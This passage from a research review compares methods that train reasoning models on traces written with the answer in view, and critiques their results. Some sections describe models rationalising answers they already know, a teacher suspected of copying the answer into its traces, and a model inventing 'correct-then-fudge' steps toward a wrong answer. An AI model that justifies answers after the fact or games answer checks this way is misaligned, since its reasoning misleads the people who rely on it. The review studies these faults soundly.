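RAVR has the best average in both runs, but by small margins. When trained on CrossThink-QA, it gets most of its lead over GRPO from GPQA-Diamond, and on the other five benchmarks it averages 45.5% to GRPO's 45.2%. The untrained model scores 21.5% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Some of every method's improvement may come from fixing that.

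The advantage in sampling is clearer. RAVR with eight attempts per question did at least as well as GRPO with 24 on the two general benchmarks, but it also needs question-only traces to calculate its reward.

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the reward for answer-conditioned traces, RAVR did worse than GRPO on both datasets. Removing the KL term, however, slightly improved results on mathematics, even though the method relies on this term to pass the teacher's traces to the student. They argue that in mathematics, the answer does little more than reveal errors and prevent overthinking, so the teacher's and the student's traces are already much alike.

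### Variational Reasoning

Zhou and colleagues train the teacher and the student as separate models. They start from a dataset of 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, each with a long trace from a stronger model, and proceed in four steps:

1. They fine-tune a base model on the dataset to get a first student.
2. They fine-tune another copy of the base model as the teacher, with the answer in its prompt.
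3. The teacher writes eight traces for each question, and each trace receives a weight.
4. They train the final student on the original trace for each question and on the teacher's trace with the highest weight.

The weight of a trace with $|r|$ tokens is

$$w(r) = \left(\frac{p(r \mid x)}{q(r \mid x, y)}\right)^{1/|r|} \times \text{(share of correct answers after } r)$$

The first factor compares how likely the first student and the teacher are to write the trace, and it is low for traces that only a model that knows the answer is likely to write. Zhou and colleagues compute the second factor by sampling several answers after the trace and checking them.

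In the second step, Zhou and colleagues depart from the lower bound by reversing the direction of the KL divergence, from $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ to $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ now stands for the true posterior. The teacher then learns to reproduce traces from a model that did not see the answer, with more weight on those that lead to correct answers. They made this change because raising the bound directly would mean training the teacher on its own traces, which went badly in pilot runs. They suspect that a teacher trained this way falls into shortcuts, such as copying the answer into the trace.

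The table compares the final students with models trained only on the dataset's original traces. It gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks and over five other scores, three of which come from a programming benchmark.

| Base model | Mathematics, original traces only | Mathematics, with the teacher's traces | Other tasks, original traces only | Other tasks, with the teacher's traces |
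|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 55.7 | 40.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 54.7 |

The gain in mathematics shrinks to 1.7 points, from 70.3% to 72.0%, with Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model. Outside mathematics, most of the improvement is in programming. The 4-billion-parameter student improved from 19.5% to 33.7% on medium-difficulty programming problems, but only from 45.0% to 45.3% on GPQA-Diamond.

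The final student trains on two traces per question and the comparison model on only one, so the extra data could explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B by taking the additional traces from the first student, which had not seen the answer. Average accuracy fell from 55.7% to 48.2% in mathematics and from 46.1% to 37.8% on the other tasks. Both of the lower averages are below those for the original traces alone, so adding the first student's traces reduced accuracy, while adding the answer-conditioned teacher's traces improved it. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that seeing the answer makes the traces more useful, though it comes from a single base model.

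### How close a prompted model comes to the posterior

One objection is that the theorem concerns the true posterior, obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the question-only model. A model with the answer in its prompt is not guaranteed to sample from that distribution. Lin and colleagues use the same symbol for both distributions, while Chen and colleagues more carefully call their prompted teacher an "engineering approximation" of the posterior.

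The approximation can fail in at least two ways. A weak model may be unable to use the answer, as GPT-J mostly was on GSM8K. A stronger model may write a fluent justification that it would almost never have produced from the question alone. Such a trace has very low probability under the true posterior because its probability under the prior is very low.

The lower bound holds for any teacher, which partly addresses this objection. A poor approximation makes the bound looser but not false. Zhou and colleagues' weights also bring the teacher's traces closer to the posterior. In principle, the ratio $p/q$ would correct the mismatch completely, but it varies too much over thousands of tokens to use. Taking the $|r|$-th root makes it stable but introduces some bias.

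Chen and colleagues use a filter instead. They remove the final answer from each of the teacher's traces and measure how likely the model is to give the gold answer, given only the question and the rest of the trace. A trace scores zero unless it makes the gold answer more likely than the traces the model writes from the question alone do on average. With this filter and the length penalty, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 54.2%, and its traces shrank from about 7,100 tokens to 3,900. With 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 69.6%, and traces became 30% shorter.

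These corrections help with traces that a model would write only if it had the answer, but do little about specious ones. "Multiply 3 by 2, then add 2" leads a student to 8 whether or not it has seen the answer, so the trace passes the filter. In the pens example, even a perfect sampler would write it 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot completely stop a model from finding shortcuts that only look like logic.

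### Traces that the teacher leaves out

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, raise a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect teacher. The KL term in the lower bound penalizes a teacher for writing traces that the student would rarely write, but has no matching penalty for leaving out traces that the student writes often. In the pens example, the student multiplies 12 by £2 almost half the time, and a teacher given the answer, 8, never does. A student trained only on the teacher's traces would get no practice at noticing and correcting this mistake, yet it might well start a new question that way.

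Their remedy is to train on both sorts of trace. For each training example, the model writes from the question alone with probability $\alpha$ and with the answer in view otherwise, with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5. The distribution that they optimize is an equal mixture of the two at every token:

$$p'(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, q(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, y)$$

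Here $r_t$ is the next token of the trace and $r_{<t}$ is everything before it. Sampling from this mixture directly requires combining two sets of probabilities for every new token, which is slow. Wen and colleagues therefore sample each whole trace from one source or the other, then reweight its tokens to correct for the difference between that source and the mixture.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions and tested it on nine benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. They also trained the model with several earlier methods under the same settings, including RAVR, which reached 47.8%, and RLPR, which samples only from the question and reached 47.9%. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments with a smaller model, RAVR had beaten RLPR by about three points, so its advantage may not carry over to other models and data.

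This comparison may be unfair to RAVR, however. Lin and colleagues also train on question-only traces, and they found that omitting this training hurt performance especially in mathematics. The formula that Wen and colleagues give for RAVR doesn't include it. If their rerun also omitted it, they tested a weaker version of RAVR that has the flaw they criticize.

The KL term was essential to their method. Reducing its weight to 0.1 made training unstable and lowered the average to 27.4%, well below the untrained model's. They also varied the share of question-only traces. An even split worked best, and using the answer for 90% of the traces worked better than using it for 10%.

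## Rationalisation: solutions that justify the answer instead of deriving it

The trace "multiply 3 by 2, then add 2" makes sense only to a writer who already knows that the pens cost £8. A student facing a new question doesn't know the total in advance. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and use.

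Their argument against answer-conditioned traces has three premises:

1. The teacher writes with the answer in view, and its traces lean on that answer.
2. The student has to solve new questions without the answer.
3. Training on a trace that leans on the answer teaches steps that the student cannot take without it.

If all three are true, a student trained on answer-conditioned traces should do worse on new questions than one trained on comparable forward traces.

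### How far traces lean on what the teacher sees

An audit in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) suggests that teachers given the answer often don't derive it independently, even though a strong teacher could. The researchers gave a model the full solution to each hard problem it had failed 12 times. Its accuracy rose substantially, whereas giving it the solution to a different problem hardly helped. But a third of the newly correct responses closely reproduced the solution, and only 45.7% included a self-contained derivation.

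A teacher that sees only the final answer has much less to copy, but it can still justify that answer instead of deriving it. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, a forward trace without the answer and an answer-conditioned trace with it. The gold answer first appeared within the first fifth of the trace in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of the forward ones. The median position of this first mention was 30% of the way through the answer-conditioned traces and 59% of the way through the forward ones.

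How much information the teacher is given also matters. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems it solved only some of the time. They counted occurrences of ten words that tend to signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct responses (%) | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per response |
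|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without the thinking behind it | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A correct solution with all the thinking behind it | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the short solution of about 640 tokens in the prompt, the model's traces stayed nearly as long and hesitant as before. Only the complete solution, including the thinking, turned them into brisk summaries. How much the model relies on the answer therefore depends on the material in the prompt.

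### Whether the student really lacks the answer

On an open question it does, but on a multiple-choice test the right answer is among the options, so a student can pick one and argue for it much as the teacher did.

This may be why Lee and colleagues saw no harm on such tests. Their student trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 54.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The student trained on forward traces scored 37.6% and 54.8%, and neither difference is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tests requiring little derivation, which fits the results equally well. Either reason might also apply to Li, Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments, where the source of the explanations made almost no difference on multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

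### What students learn from these traces

Open mathematics problems gave a very different result. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student, with the same 935 problems and the same answer-match filter for both kinds of trace. Training on forward traces changed the student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 95.2% to 95.1%, while training on answer-conditioned traces lowered it to 78.9%. The gap between the two trained models was about 20 points on the two hardest levels, but there was no gap on the easiest problems. On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the model trained on forward traces scored 71.7% and the one trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 44.4%.

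Length does not explain the gap. The answer-conditioned traces were about a quarter shorter, but when the researchers cut each forward trace to the length of its counterpart, the student still scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

The harm varied greatly between models. Across eight models, each trained on its own traces, the gap on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Answer-conditioned traces can still improve a model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with them, compared with 89.7% with forward traces.

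Much of the harm came from a small part of the text. Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that did not. In the main run, the student trained on the early-answer traces scored 64.2%, and the one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Forward traces for the same two sets of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%, so differences between the problems don't explain the gap. The researchers then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each early-answer trace, typically 1.4% of the text. The student trained on what remained scored 88.8%.

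This supports a narrower version of the claim that answer-conditioned traces teach bad moves. If most steps in a trace depended on knowing the answer, deleting one line should not have helped so much. The students seem mainly to have picked up a habit of announcing an answer early. The teacher has been given the answer when it does this, so a student that copies the habit has to guess. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces announced its answer early in 48.7% of its solutions, against 36.5% for the other student. It also failed to produce an answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4%.

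The wording of the teacher's prompt mattered more than whether the teacher saw the answer. The prompt behind the 78.9% score had asked for reasoning that arrives at the answer. When Lee and colleagues still showed the answer but told the teacher to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral wordings, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Showing the teacher the answer thus lowered the student's score by about a point, and asking the teacher to argue towards it lowered the score by about 15 more.

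Kim and colleagues found an even larger drop when the teacher saw complete solutions. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct traces, either solution-guided or forward. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 37.9% to 12.7% with the solution-guided traces and rose to 40.0% with the forward traces. They blame the loss of expressions of uncertainty, which help a model notice that it may be on the wrong path. However, the guided traces were also only about a sixth as long, and the comparison doesn't control for length. Lee and colleagues did control for length, but the difference in length was much smaller in their case.

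There is also evidence that a student can often take the steps in an answer-conditioned trace. In the ExPO experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that a model's own explanations of a known answer were more in-distribution for it than expert solutions, but less so than its forward traces. Answer-conditioned traces improved a student in the Variational Reasoning experiments, which also favoured traces that the student might have written itself.

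*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a teacher trained with a similar aim. The teacher sees the solution and is rewarded when its explanation makes that solution more likely for the student. It loses reward for tokens that the student would be very unlikely to produce given only the question and the explanation so far. Without this penalty, the teacher could write text that raises the solution's probability but contains no logic to learn from.

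### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues measured how strongly a trace depends on the answer, a dependence they call *anchoring*. They used whole chat responses as answers. Qwen3-Max, a large model, wrote and repeatedly revised a response to each of 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has 4 billion parameters, then received each query with its response and wrote a trace leading from the query to the response.

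*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace. The measure ignores very common words and words that are already in the question:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, \min(n_r(w),\, n_y(w))}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, n_y(w)}$$

Here $n_r(w)$ and $n_y(w)$ are the counts of the word $w$ in the trace and in the answer, and $\text{idf}(w)$ is a weight, larger for rarer words. Suppose someone asks what to grow on a windowsill and the answer's only distinctive words are "basil", "mint" and "thyme", with equal weights. A trace that mentions basil and mint scores 2/3.

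*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much surer the model becomes about each next token when it can see the answer:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the trace and $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model gives all the probability to one next token. If the model gives eight herbs equal probability without the answer, the entropy is 3 bits. If it gives basil all the probability when the answer is included, the entropy drops to zero, and that token adds 3 bits to the sum. Peng and colleagues calculate the difference at only five points in each trace to save computation.

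Entropy measures how certain a model is, regardless of which word it favours. A model that is certain of "rosemary" without the answer and certain of "basil" with it would score zero at that point, even though the answer changed its choice. The researchers also calculated KL divergences, which do register such a switch, and these ranked their main methods in much the same way.

*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how far the trace gives the answer away. Let $\ell(y \mid \cdot)$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Then

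$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x, r) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)}$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. If a model gives "8" a probability of 1/16 from the pens question alone and 1/2 after reading the trace, its log-probability (in base 2) rises from −4 to −1. The score is 3/4.

A valid derivation also makes its answer easy to predict, which is a problem for this measure. "12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and each group costs £2" leaves almost no doubt that the answer is 8, as a good trace should. RAVR rewards a trace for making the gold answer more likely, which is nearly the same quantity that probabilistic anchoring treats as a fault. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning makes its answer predictable to some extent and are suspicious only of disproportionately high scores, but they don't give a threshold.

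For a short gold answer, the measure therefore cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a leak. It is more reasonable for chat responses, where a good trace can determine the approach without determining every example and phrase. In these experiments, ordinary answer-conditioned traces removed only about 6% of the model's uncertainty about the response.

### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

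The obvious remedy is to tell the teacher not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues first used a plain prompt asking for a response and a detailed explanation of how to reach it. Their suppression prompt adds an instruction, repeated three times, not to state or hint at anything from the response in the explanation. A stronger version forbids any sign that the teacher has seen the answer and warns that "you will be severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" after a leak.

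The table gives the results, along with those for the researchers' own method, skeleton-guided generation (SSR). Scores on the trajectory and probabilistic measures are rescaled so that 0 is the average for forward traces and 50 is the median of the four methods. The lexical scores use a similar scale. The last column gives the share of traces that scored below 50 on both the trajectory and probabilistic measures.

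| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low-anchoring traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1 |
| SSR | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8 |

The stronger prompt lowered the lexical score slightly, from 41.9 to 40.5, but raised the trajectory score from 47.5 to 52.7. The traces contained fewer of the answer's words, but seeing the answer helped more in predicting their tokens. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model rationalises more subtly and more heavily.

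The rise in the trajectory score is not very robust. When Qwen3-8B replaced the 4-billion-parameter model, the score rose only from 49.6 to 50.4, and the share of low-anchoring traces rose slightly instead of falling. The lexical scores are identical in the two analyses, which suggests that the larger model scored the same traces. If so, the size of the effect depends heavily on the scoring model.

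An earlier version of the work used a different measure, based on how evenly entropy was spread along a trace. Its scores also suggested that suppression backfires, at 57.4 and 58.4 for the two suppression prompts and 55.9 for the plain one. After the researchers recalibrated the measure against forward traces, the scores were 10.65, 11.53 and 10.88, and they dropped it. When two other language models rated 500 traces for dependence on the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rated suppressed traces very slightly more dependent than plain ones, and GPT-5.4 rated them slightly less dependent.

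Peng and colleagues hypothesise that *ironic process theory* explains the rise. According to this psychological theory, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one because they have to keep checking that they aren't. A model told to hide an answer might likewise have to keep track of it. The researchers list signs that would support the hypothesis, such as more attention to the answer while the model writes the trace, but leave the tests to future work.

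Other experiments give the hypothesis only limited support. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a certain word, then measured the word's probability after varying amounts of other text. In most of the models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. But the instruction contains the word, and a recent mention may make a word more likely whether or not it is forbidden.

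Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, separated these two possibilities. Their prompts forbade a concept, asked for it, or left it out, and they trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the model's internal activations. Forbidden concepts were much easier to detect than absent ones, but requested concepts were easier still overall. The plain prompt in Peng and colleagues' experiment also contains the answer, so the relevant comparison is between the two kinds of prompt that mention the concept. That comparison is evidence against the hypothesis overall, although a few individual parts of the model responded more strongly to forbidden concepts.

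Asking a teacher to hold back the answer can work. Lee and colleagues recovered about 12 of the 16 lost points by instructing the teacher to derive first and reveal the answer at the end. That instruction requires a derivation, while the suppression prompts mostly list what the teacher must not reveal. A single number may also be easier to hold back than the contents of a whole chat response.

### Writing a skeleton first

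Peng and colleagues propose giving the teacher something else to follow. In *Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning*, or SSR, the teacher sees the question and answer and first writes a skeleton $S$, a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarize, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of what to do. The description must not reveal any results, so it might say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". For the pens question, a skeleton could be:

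1. Plan: decide which quantity the offer puts a price on.
2. Infer: count how many of those the order contains.
3. Infer: multiply by the price of one.

The teacher then writes the full trace $r$ given the skeleton $S$, the question $x$ and the answer $y$. The full procedure samples $S$ from $p(S \mid x, y)$ and then $r$ from $p(r \mid S, x, y)$.

The method relies on the skeleton being too coarse to carry much of the answer. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits of information. For a skeleton with $n$ steps, the researchers prove a bound that comes to

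$$I(y; S \mid x) \leq 3n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i$$

where $I(y; S \mid x)$ is the information that the skeleton carries about the answer and $\varepsilon_i$ limits how much leaks through the $i$-th description. Eight tags could carry up to 24 bits. That is very little compared with a long chat response, but an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and takes only 10 bits. The bound therefore offers no protection for short gold answers. It also covers only the skeleton, and the teacher can still take information directly from the answer when it writes the trace.

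SSR lowered all three anchoring scores and raised the share of low-anchoring traces from 38.0% to 54.8%. Peng and colleagues call these traces "authentic reasoning", which is too strong because the cut-off of 50 comes from the methods being compared, not from an independent standard of good reasoning. SSR's trajectory score of 33.3 also closes only about 30% of the gap between the plain prompt and forward generation.

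Another check indicates that the answer was still shaping the traces. The researchers replaced the visible answer with a different one, had the teacher write a new trace, and measured how much the wording changed. On a scale where higher means more change, SSR scored 0.799 and the plain prompt 0.812.

Models don't always follow the SSR prompt, and sometimes leave out tags or put results in the skeleton. SSR-D, the distilled version, trains a teacher to follow the format:

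1. Qwen3-Max writes temporary traces for a set of questions and answers.
2. Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, divides each trace into tagged steps and rewrites the steps as a skeleton.
3. Fine-tuning on these examples turns Qwen3-235B into an SSR teacher.
4. The teacher writes skeletons and traces for 100,000 new question-answer pairs, and the students train on them.

The students' training objective adds the loss on the skeleton to the loss on the trace:

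$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(S \mid x, y) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, y, S)$$

As written, this formula includes the answer $y$ in the student's inputs. This seems inconsistent with the paper's own argument, because the student won't have the answer to a new question.

The two model judges rated SSR-D traces clearly less dependent on the answer than plain ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rated them 2.70 against 3.56, and GPT-5.4 rated them 3.04 against 4.48. The prompted version of SSR made much less difference, with ratings of 3.45 and 4.16 respectively.

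### Results for students trained on chat queries

Peng and colleagues trained four student models on traces for 100,000 LMArena queries. Qwen3-235B wrote the traces for every method, but was fine-tuned first for SSR-D. The table gives scores on two of the four main benchmarks. ArenaHard uses a model to judge responses to difficult user requests. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts across a multi-turn conversation.

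| Student and benchmark | Plain prompt | Suppression | Stronger suppression | SSR | SSR-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ArenaHard | 50.8 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, ArenaHard | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, ArenaHard | 41.7 | 42.3 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| NBG4-3B, ArenaHard | 32.4 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiChallenge | 38.2 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
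| Qwen3-32B, MultiChallenge | 43.8 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MultiChallenge | 38.9 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 42.0 |
| NBG4-3B, MultiChallenge | 34.5 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

SSR-D beat the plain prompt by 3.8 to 9.1 points on ArenaHard and by 1.2 to 3.1 points on MultiChallenge. The MultiChallenge gains are small, since 3.1 points is about eight of the test's 273 conversations. But they appear with all four students, and SSR-D also did best on the other two benchmarks, which test emotional intelligence and the ability to follow precise instructions.

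Suppression slightly raised every ArenaHard score and lowered every MultiChallenge score. Peng and colleagues link the lower MultiChallenge scores to the higher trajectory anchoring in suppressed traces. But if trajectory anchoring alone determined how useful a trace is, the ArenaHard scores should have fallen too.

It is also unclear how much of SSR-D's advantage comes from weaker anchoring, because its teacher had additional training on material derived from Qwen3-Max's traces and may just have become better at writing traces. SSR without distillation is a cleaner comparison, because the same teacher, without that additional training, wrote both its traces and the plain ones. Its gains are 1.9 to 5.5 points on ArenaHard and about one point on MultiChallenge.

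An ablation with Qwen3-8B suggests that planning first is important. When the teacher wrote the skeleton and the trace together instead of finishing the skeleton first, the ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the plain prompt's 50.8. Removing the step descriptions gave 53.4, and removing the tags gave 55.8.

### The fall on AIME 2025

In the paper's most striking result, training on plain answer-conditioned traces reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025, a test unlike the training data, from 70.0% to 33.3%.

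| Training traces | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| Plain prompt | 33.3 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
| Suppression | 35.0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 60.1 |
| Stronger suppression | 33.3 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 61.1 |
| SSR | 40.0 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| SSR-D | 44.2 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 65.2 |

Peng and colleagues take the fall as evidence that rationalised traces teach harmful habits. That may explain part of it, but the experiment can't show how much. The training data were chat queries with little mathematics, as the researchers point out, and fine-tuning on one kind of task can damage a model's performance on another. Training a student on forward traces for the same queries and testing it on the AIME problems would separate these causes. The table includes no such student, and the paper's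 smaller comparison with forward sampling covers only ArenaHard.

Trace length could matter too. Traces in the anchoring experiments averaged fewer than 400 tokens, while the model in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote about 13,000 tokens per mathematics problem. If the training traces were as short as those in the anchoring experiments, the students may have learned to stop reasoning too soon, whether or not the traces relied on the answer.

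Lee and colleagues provide the missing control, but in a different setting. They also trained Qwen3-8B, and their forward-trained student beat the answer-conditioned one by 27 points on AIME problems, so answer-conditioned generation can do that much damage without any change of subject. However, their prompt explicitly asked for reasoning that arrives at the answer, and small changes to that wording removed most of the harm on MATH-500. The 27 points therefore cannot simply be subtracted from Peng and colleagues' 37.

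SSR-D brought Qwen3-8B back up to 44.2%, recovering about 30% of the loss. That is about three more of the 30 problems than with the plain prompt, and some of the gain may come from the better-trained teacher. With prompted SSR, which used the same teacher and queries as the plain prompt, Qwen3-8B solved two more problems than with the plain prompt, and Qwen3-32B solved no more. Most of the loss is still unexplained, and the training data, the length of the traces and the remaining dependence on the answer could all have contributed.

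## Wrong gold answers, wrong steps, and the checks that catch them

A trace can rely on the gold answer and still be sound. Other traces are wrong, and the fault may lie in the steps or in the gold answer itself. For the 12 pens at 3 for £2, "3 × 2 = 6, add 2" reaches the correct answer, £8, by invalid steps, which could be replaced with valid ones. The trace "12 − 3 = 9" is written to reach a wrong gold answer, and it can't be repaired because no valid reasoning leads to £9.

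### Why the answer-match filter loses its force

Once the teacher has seen the answer, the usual filter catches neither fault. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 40% of a model's traces are valid, valid traces end in the gold answer 95% of the time, and invalid ones do so 10% of the time. With forward generation, the share of valid traces among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.95}{0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.38}{0.44} \approx 0.86$$

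The filter works because a valid trace is 9.5 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. A teacher that has the answer can end every trace with it, so both pass rates become 100%:

$$\frac{0.40 \times 1}{0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 1} = 0.40$$

The filter now discards nothing, and the valid share stays where it was.

Showing the teacher the answer may change the share of valid traces even before filtering. A teacher that sampled perfectly from the posterior would write valid traces 86% of the time, while one that produces fluent justifications might do so less than 40% of the time. Every trace passes the filter in either case, so we can't use a high pass rate to tell which kind of teacher wrote them.

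Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-32B write more than 500,000 traces for multiple-choice medical questions, with the correct option and relevant Wikipedia text in the prompt. The answer-match filter discarded less than 5% of them. This is about what one would expect from a model that is given the answer, though they take it as a good sign. Without the answer, the same model got about 69% of the English test questions from the larger source dataset right, so the filter would have discarded roughly three in ten traces written that way.

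Forward generation gives some accidental protection against wrong gold answers. A model that reasons validly about the pens gets 8, which doesn't match the gold answer of 9, so the filter removes the question from the training set. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label *inactive* if the model can't produce a path to it and *active* if it can. Active labels get through a forward filter because the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the dataset. Answer-conditioned generation can make almost any wrong label active, since the teacher only has to make up a justification for it.

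Given a wrong answer, models will often write reasoning that leads to it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic wrong solutions for testing tutoring software. They took 2,220 maths problems, each with a wrong answer, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 twelve times per problem to write a pupil's reasoning that leads to that answer. The model could reply that no plausible mistake leads to the answer, but the 26,640 requests produced 26,584 reasoning traces. The prompt explicitly asked for a mistake, which probably made the model more likely to comply.

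Some of the solutions are crude. In one problem, Julia buys a packet of spoons, her husband adds 5, she uses 3, and 12 are left. The packet held 10 spoons, but the wrong answer was 4. Claude set up the right equation, solved it to get 10, and then subtracted 6 without justification. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". A filter that only checks whether the final answer is 4 would accept this solution.

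### Right answers from wrong steps

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues describe six kinds of flawed trace from STaR's CommonsenseQA runs. All of them end in the gold answer.

| Flaw | Question and gold answer | What the trace offers as reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | What might someone get from learning about science? Increased knowledge | Learning about science would increase knowledge |
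| Assumes the answer | A singer's foot catches on a wire. What small thing does he have? A stumble | The answer must be something that makes him stumble |
| Gives no reason | Where can one gain knowledge, other than from school or text? A meeting | The answer is a meeting |
| Invents a fact about the case | What might happen to a bottle that someone hits? Breaking | The bottle is broken |
| Makes an irrelevant point | A squirrel runs home. Where is the small dog barking? Up a tree | Squirrels are not small dogs |
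| Follows the hint | Where did Billy wait for his wife to arrive from France? A train station | People wait for flights at airports |

The last trace has both faults. Its gold answer is doubtful, since "airport" was also an option. The reasoning sensibly supports "airport", but the conclusion switches to "train station". This happened in runs where Zelikman and colleagues had left hints in some of the training prompts, and the model seems to have learned that the hinted option is always right.

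Reaching the right answer by luck is harder in open-ended mathematics problems, but models still do it. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give an example from the open model Gemma-2-27B in *Shape of Thought*. In the problem, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. The model counted three cases: English with both maths courses, English with algebra "and another math course", and English with geometry "and another math course". All three describe English with both maths courses, which leaves three choices for the fourth course, so the model counted the same three programmes three times and got 9. The correct answer is also 9, because three programmes include both maths courses, three include algebra but not geometry, and three include geometry but not algebra.

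Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers from each of Gemma and Qwen, and judged four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's fundamentally flawed. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, miscalculations and misread concepts as flaws in solutions that reach the right answer. In one trace, the model assumed the values of an unknown function at 0, ½ and 1 and built its answer on them.

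Stronger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with faulty reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with faulty reasoning. The researchers chose questions that faulty reasoning can solve, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably much lower.

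### How often the gold answer is wrong

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, audited samples from fifteen popular test sets. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Among the 3,062 questions from the fourteen text-only sets, they corrected 26 gold answers and removed 310 questions as badly written.

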